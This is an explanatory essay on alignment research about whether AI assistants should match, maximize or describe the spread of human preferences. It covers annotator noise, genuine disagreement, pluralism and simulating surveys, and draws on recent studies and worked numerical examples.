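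Questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three responses, two of which broke a requirement they had been told to check, such as installation within a week.

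| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant and accepted more of its responses. Some of the extra acceptance was probably justified, because the responses also fitted their preferences better. But they accepted 60% of responses with a mistake on a topic that a question had covered, compared with only 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere. Asking about a topic seems to give people the impression that the assistant has dealt with it correctly.

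### Predicting what the user wants

An assistant that remembers a user can sometimes infer what they prefer without asking. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) infers traits such as "concise" or "empathetic" from a user's past choices between pairs of answers. For a new prompt, it finds the most similar earlier prompt and adds the traits that suited that prompt to the new request. This accounts for about 5% of the time needed to produce an answer.

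The method looks for a similar prompt because a person's preferences vary from prompt to prompt. One person in the data preferred step-by-step instructions for cooking lasagne but flowing prose for advice on last-minute studying, so a single profile of that person would have been wrong about one of the two.

A prediction also has to be fairly accurate before the system should act on it. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, and the system's guesses are equally accurate for users who prefer A and users who prefer B. If it is right 60% of the time, following its guesses serves 60 people in 100, while always giving A serves 70. When it guesses B, there is still about a 61% chance that the user prefers A. The system should give B only if its guesses are right more than 70% of the time.

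Personalization doesn't always improve predictions much. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 annotators into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The two models correctly predicted which of two summaries an annotator preferred 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a single shared model and 50% for random guessing. The study was small and preliminary, but it shows that sorting people into groups doesn't by itself reveal what they want.

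The table compares the options for a 70/30 split, leaving out mistakes in the answers themselves.

| Policy | People served | Main cost | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 70% | The minority never gets B | Knowing which answer is more popular |
| One draw, matching | 58% | Fewer people get what they want | Knowing the shares |
| Two draws, matching | 79% | Two answers to generate and compare | Knowing the shares |
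| List A and B | 100% | A longer response to read | Knowing both answers |
| Ask first | 100% | An extra exchange | A user who can say what they want |
| Predict, with 90% accuracy | 90% | Storing personal data | A record of past choices |

### What remains for random matching

When a user can read both answers or say which one they want, random matching doesn't help, even for deciding which answer to list first. If half of users read only the first answer, listing A first serves 85% of people, while choosing the first answer by random matching serves 79%.

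If the system can give only one answer and knows nothing about the user, the case for always giving A still holds. Matching is better when the system makes two independent draws from exactly two possible answers, but a developer who can arrange that can usually have the system list both answers instead.

Random draws are more useful when the aim is variety across many separate conversations. Halpern and colleagues note that sampling from a mixture of policies counters models' tendency to reuse a small set of high-scoring responses, which is especially useful in creative work. If thousands of novelists ask for a plot, a list helps each of them, but they may all get the same list. Drawing plots at random spreads the novelists across different plots, and the probabilities don't have to match the share of people who like each one.

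Exact proportions matter when the goal is to reproduce how often different responses occur in a stated population, which *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls distributional pluralism. For example, a researcher who uses a model to simulate 1,000 survey replies may want 300 of them to favor B.

As Foster's tests showed, models don't reliably produce requested frequencies unaided. In tests on a small model in *Sample What You Say* (2026), remedies that needed no further training removed at most 19% of the excess error, and the paper's own training method removed 36%. The researcher would do better to have the model write both kinds of reply and let an ordinary program choose 300 of one and 700 of the other.

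## Which disagreements are worth reproducing

A system that matches preference shares reproduces whatever split is in its data, including one that comes from error. If 30% of recorded choices favor answer B, some may come from people who really prefer B, and others from careless clicks, false beliefs or different readings of the question. A developer needs to know how much each of these contributes before deciding whether to reproduce the 30%.

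### Noise and real differences

A 70/30 split among 100 people can arise because 70 always pick A and 30 always pick B, or because A is better for all 100 but each person picks B 30% of the time by mistake.

Matching gives 30 people in 100 the worse answer in the noisy population and benefits nobody, whereas the B answers at least reflect what some people want when the population is divided.

Two different people agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, in both populations, so a developer needs a second choice from the same person to tell the populations apart. Everyone in the divided population repeats their choice, while people in the noisy one repeat theirs only 58% of the time.

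Most real populations fall between these extremes. If p is a person's own probability of picking A, and p averages 0.7 across the population, the chance that a person repeats their choice is

0.58 + 2 × Var(p)

The variance of p across people, Var(p), is 0 when everyone is alike and 0.21 when everyone has a firm preference. A developer can therefore measure real differences between people by comparing how often they agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other.

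A developer can tell stable preferences from random choices only if the data show who made each choice. The same person doesn't have to judge the same prompt twice. Suppose two prompts each come with a short and a long answer, and 30% of people pick the long one each time. If a fixed group likes long answers, 30% of people pick the long answer both times. If everyone chooses at random, with a 30% chance of picking the long answer each time, only 9% pick it both times.

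*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

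If everyone has a firm preference and slips equally often, a 68% repeat rate implies that 20% of choices are slips, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A population split about 83/17 would then produce a recorded split of 70/30, and a system that matched the recorded split would give B almost twice as often as it should. This estimate is rough, because some of the ten people may have changed their minds or called the two answers equal the second time.

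The opposite pattern, in which people disagree with each other but agree with themselves, also occurs. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again, their ratings never moved by more than one point. Agreement between people was much weaker, at 0.33 to 0.61 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. However, these were judgments of similarity, not preferences.

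In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing sets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges with a chatbot. In 20% of these cases, the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, 29% of the ratings for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points.

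These errors may not cancel out, so a developer cannot assume that collecting more ratings will remove them. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be mechanical, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

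Inconsistent choices can reflect real preferences. A person may want coffee on seven mornings in ten and tea on the other three. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference for it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that changes in an annotator's state during the work systematically distort their labels. A developer would have to record the circumstances of each choice, as well as who made it, to tell changing preferences from distorted labels.

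### Slips, false beliefs, tastes and values

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why annotators disagree about chatbot answers. It uses two datasets, each with over 10,000 pairs of answers and several annotators per pair. Setting aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause. The table leaves out three causes that never exceeded 10%. Its columns can add up to more than 100% because one disagreement may have several causes.

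| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual inclinations rather than annotators' mistakes. Their evidence makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because a disagreement can have a sensible reason behind it even if the same annotator would choose differently next time. Even strong preferences failed to repeat about a quarter of the time in the three-day test.

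Whether a disagreement is worth reproducing depends on its cause. Slips are the easiest to deal with because a majority vote removes most of them. If all annotators prefer A but each independently picks B by mistake 20% of the time, the majority of five annotators will pick A 94% of the time. A system that matched the annotators' shares would still pick B about 20% of the time.

False beliefs are harder to detect. Someone who thinks that seven times eight is 54 will probably choose that answer every time, so asking repeatedly makes the belief look like a firm preference. A developer has to check the answer against an outside source. This is why Xiao and colleagues restrict matching to prompts without a single correct answer. Their other reason is that the reward model may be unreliable on some prompts.

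When the prompt is unclear, people may want the same thing but read the words differently. In one HelpSteer2 prompt, the user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One answer describes such a server, and the other starts to act like one. We learn little about people's values from a split vote here, and asking the user would settle what they meant.

Differences in taste rarely call for matching preference shares, because a user who prefers shorter answers, for example, can ask for them and the system can remember the request.

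Disagreements about values are the most natural case for matching, but in some of them one answer is harmful. MultiPref includes a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer is that there are none, and the other lists some. Xiao and colleagues' restriction doesn't clearly exclude this prompt, because people could call the answer a matter of opinion. A system that matched preferences would then recommend hitting pets as often as people favored it.

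*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) recognizes this problem and suggests limiting the system to reasonable answers, meaning those with some evidence behind them or that a large part of the population accepts. If 60% of people prefer A, 30% prefer B and 10% prefer a harmful answer, the system could drop the harmful one and give A two thirds of the time and B one third. But popularity cannot be the only test, since a harmful answer may be popular. The paper allows for further restrictions, such as safety rules, and someone other than the population being matched has to set those.

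Even when a developer has identified a real disagreement, the reward model may not represent it. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one answer about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. This happened even when the training data included every annotator's choice, not just the majority's. A policy that matched such a reward model would give the minority's answer too rarely.

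### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can reflect a variety of views. An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerable model answers from a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a stated population does.

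*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* illustrates three kinds of pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. An Overton pluralistic model explains all three positions in one reply. A steerable model, told to prioritize people with limited mobility, argues consistently from that priority. A distributionally pluralistic model supports a broad expansion in 50% of its replies, an expansion with exemptions in 30% and no change in 20%.

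Only distributional pluralism requires a model to match preference shares. A model can achieve Overton and steerable pluralism without any randomness, and a model that matches perfectly may still be unable to explain a minority's view or argue from it on request. Sorensen and colleagues say that random answers are undesirable where a model's behavior needs tight control.

### When the spread of opinion is the answer

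Matching is most clearly useful when the goal is to reproduce how people answer, such as when simulating a survey before paying real respondents. The simulation should include harmful opinions too, because a researcher who wants to know how many people approve of hitting pets needs a model that doesn't leave those people out.

How a developer scores a model determines whether it learns to match human preference shares. Suppose the model has to predict one randomly chosen person's answer. An accuracy score counts how often its prediction is correct. A log score is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's answer. The table shows the average scores when 70% of people say yes.

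| Model's probability of "yes" | Accuracy if it draws its answer | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −0.69 |
| 70% | 58% | −0.61 |
| 90% | 66% | −0.76 |
| 100% | 70% | Minus infinity |

If 70% of people say yes, a model maximizes its accuracy by always saying yes. It gets the best log score by matching that share, for the same reason that Kelly's gambler bets in proportion to the probabilities. But the log score depends only on the probabilities the model assigns, so the model can match the share by reporting "70% yes" without drawing its answers at random.

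In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) used a log score to train a small model, Llama-3.2 1B, on survey results from OpinionQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center. Jo measured how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of options, to turn the model's distribution into the public's. On questions the model had not seen, training reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.13. Finding the single best temperature for all questions reduced it only to 0.17.

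Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on others. Its predictions improved for nearly every combination of topics, and the gains were largest when the topics were related. For example, training on questions about COVID-19 helped the model predict opinions about trust in institutions.

Open-ended questions were much harder. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*. One was to name something people read besides books, and 49 of 100 people had said magazines and 43 newspapers. On unseen questions, the trained model still misplaced about two thirds of its probability, seven percentage points less than before training.

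The training had side effects that were hard to predict. The model trained on surveys did worse on a test of general knowledge. The one trained on *Family Feud* did better, but it broke off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without punchlines. A developer might therefore prefer a separate model for simulating surveys.

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs no survey results for training. For each question and country, a language model chooses relevant characteristics, such as religion or education, in addition to age and gender. The method uses public statistics to build groups with different combinations of these characteristics. A model then writes several perspectives for each group, predicts how a person with each perspective would answer, and averages the predictions.

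The test of the new method used four open models and GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,088 questions and survey results from 131 countries. Scores are Jensen–Shannon distances, which are zero when two distributions are identical. The new method scored 0.27 to 0.29, compared with 0.33 to 0.36 for Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that averages the predictions of models trained on different communities' texts. Across this test and a separate one on health questions, the new method reduced the distance by 8.4% to 26.4%.

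The remaining errors are large. On a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.27 is at least as bad as predicting that 40% of people will say yes when 70% do. On a subset of the questions, other researchers' method, which trains on real survey results, did better than the new method with one of the four base models (0.22 versus 0.29) but worse with the other three.

Wu and colleagues also found that giving every group equal weight predicted national opinion slightly better than weighting groups by size. Weighting by size should work best when the predictions for each group are accurate, but they were less accurate for the larger groups, which helps explain the result. A more accurate national prediction therefore doesn't show that the model predicts each group's opinions accurately.

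*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives a hypothetical example of how badly this can go wrong.

| | People who prefer A | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, half the population | 80% | 20% |
| Group 2, half the population | 20% | 80% |
| Whole population | 50% | 50% |

The model matches the overall population exactly but swaps the two groups' preferences. Its results would work for a researcher who needs only the total. A researcher who breaks them down by group, or a user who asks what people in group 1 think, would get the opposite of the right answer.

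### Drawing an opinion or describing the spread

A model that has learned the preference shares can either sample one opinion for each reply, in proportion to those shares, or describe the whole spread in a single reply, such as "About 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B."

Matching preference shares suits someone who needs many separate replies that together resemble a population. A researcher may want to test whether a questionnaire's later questions make sense for people who gave different earlier answers, or to simulate a town in which residents argue with each other. A description of the population would give the researcher no individuals to work with.

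A description is better for someone who wants to know what the population thinks. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain's choice may depend on whether customers prefer the vegan dish by 90% to 10% or the meat dish by 80% to 20%. The chain would learn very little from a single drawn reply that recommends the vegan dish. Even with 100 draws, an estimated share of 70% would be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. Jo gives a similar example of a Californian voter who wants to know how other Californians are likely to vote on a ballot measure.

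A person making their own choice may need neither matching nor maximizing. If they are deciding whether to support car-free streets, the reasons for each position are more useful than its popularity, and they could mistake one randomly drawn position for the model's considered advice. For much advice of this kind, Sorensen and colleagues recommend Overton pluralism, in which a single reply gives several perspectives. Such replies are longer, but a developer can train a model to produce them directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for doing this with a single small model.

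Listing positions without their shares can make them seem equally well supported, as when a reply gives one paragraph to a view held by 97% of experts and another to a view held by 3%. Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support or certainty each answer has. The shares are then useful information, even though the model never uses them as probabilities for its own answers.

### Whose opinions count

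A researcher simulating a survey usually specifies the population, but a general assistant has no such instruction. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population a model like ChatGPT should match and point out that for many open-ended questions nobody has measured how often people give each response.

Whether users or countries are weighted equally can change whether an option has a majority. Suppose an assistant has 90 million users in one country, where 20% prefer A, and 10 million in another, where 90% do. A's share is 27% if every user counts equally and 55% if each country does. A system that matched the share among all users would give A to only 27% of users in the smaller country, although 90% of them prefer it.

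The system could instead match preference shares in the user's country. This would make its answers more familiar to most users, but countries also contain groups that disagree, and some religious and linguistic communities cross borders. The user's country would also be the wrong population to match when someone in Brazil asks how to behave at a funeral in Japan.

Narrower groups are not always better, because there is less data about them. With 1,000 respondents, a measured share of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If only ten of those respondents share a certain age, gender and religion, the standard error for a 70% share among them is about 14 points. A system that matched those ten people's answers would mostly be reproducing sampling error.

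The people who supply preference data often belong to none of these populations. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that managers and clients often decide which values annotators should apply, so the recorded choices may not reflect even the annotators' own preferences.

Ziems and colleagues also point out that a system can affect people who don't use it. If a model helps doctors write clinical notes, those notes affect patients. Matching the preferences of all the doctors who use the model would still leave out the patients' preferences.
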